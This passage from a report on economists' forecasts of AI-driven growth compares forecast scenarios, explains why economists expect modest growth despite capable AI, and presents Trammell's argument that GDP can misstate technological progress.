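| Anthropic's extreme scenario | Does almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 15% a year in 2030 |
| Korinek and Suh | Does every task within 20 years | About 18% a year |
| GATE, default settings | Automates most tasks within 20 years | About 30% a year by 2035 |

### Why the same capabilities lead to different forecasts

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the split largely to how seriously economists take weak links. The survey's scenario leaves plenty of room for this disagreement because it has AI surpassing people at most tasks, not all of them. Someone who accepts the scenario could forecast 3.5% growth if they think the remaining tasks are essential and hard to replace, or explosive growth if they expect machines to take over those tasks within a few years.

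Respondents were also told that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. In the explanations summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. But their median forecast was for a period 15 to 20 years after the machines arrived, so these delays would have to be long to explain it. Some economists gave other reasons, such as an ageing population, wars, or enough people leaving work to reduce output.

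The two sides also draw different lessons from history. Skeptics note that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year through electrification, cars and computers, so another impressive technology is a weak reason to expect a different rate. People who expect an explosion look further back, to the accelerations that came with farming and industry. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy accepts that those accelerations make another one possible, but says that people don't usually attribute them, or the rapid growth of some Asian economies, to a sudden influx of intelligence. That is a fair reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about what such an influx would do, because none has ever occurred.

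Economists are also quite unsure about future growth, much more than their median forecasts show. If AI progress is rapid, their typical 80% confidence range for growth in the late 2040s is 1 to 7% a year.

The share of income that goes to AI may eventually help show whether bottlenecks are limiting growth. If that share shrinks even as AI keeps improving and spreading, as has happened with computers since 2000, they probably are. If it rises for many years while the share going to wages keeps falling, machines are probably taking over tasks faster than the remaining tasks can become bottlenecks.

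### What GDP can miss

This report has so far treated GDP growth as a reasonable measure of progress. The economist Philip Trammell, one of Karger's co-authors, thinks it could be a very poor one for the coming decades. He agrees that people usually live better in countries with higher GDP, and that a given country is usually better off when its GDP is higher. But he argues that we can infer little from this about which of two possible technological futures would be better.

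The problem comes from how statisticians calculate growth. They weight the growth in each good's quantity by that good's share of spending. If a good takes up 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth.

Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food until someone invents string quartets. Suppose food output, and therefore the whole economy, grows by 10% a year. Once people have plenty to eat, they start spending 80% of their money on concerts, whose number stays the same. Food output still grows by 10%, but it now makes up only a fifth of spending, so measured growth falls to 2%. The invention has lowered measured growth even though everyone has as much food as before and music as well.

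He regards this as a deeper problem than the usual complaint that GDP leaves out free goods, housework and health, which economists could in principle add. Even with those included, total measured growth can depend on the order in which inventions arrive. If cheap food makes people spend more on music, a later improvement in music counts for more than if it had come first. So two countries could end up with the same goods but different growth records. The problem would disappear only if everyone had the same tastes and spent their money in the same proportions at every income, but people's spending shifts as they get richer.

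Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. That weakens some of the evidence for weak links. For example, Charles Jones notes that computers became 100 million times more powerful while growth stayed near 2%. This is good evidence that computers did not make GDP explode, but weaker evidence that they changed technology only a little. Economists calculate total factor productivity from real GDP, so it has the same weakness, as do the estimates of how much harder research has become, which rely on it.

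In a cost-disease economy where people spent nearly all their money on human teachers, nurses and musicians, cheaper energy and better medicines would barely affect measured growth, however fast they came. Economists who forecast 3.5% growth could be right about GDP even if technology were changing faster than ever. But a forecaster who predicts 30% GDP growth cannot use Trammell's argument to explain away growth of 3%, and anyone who claims that progress is fast despite slow growth has to point to other evidence, such as longer lives or cheaper power.
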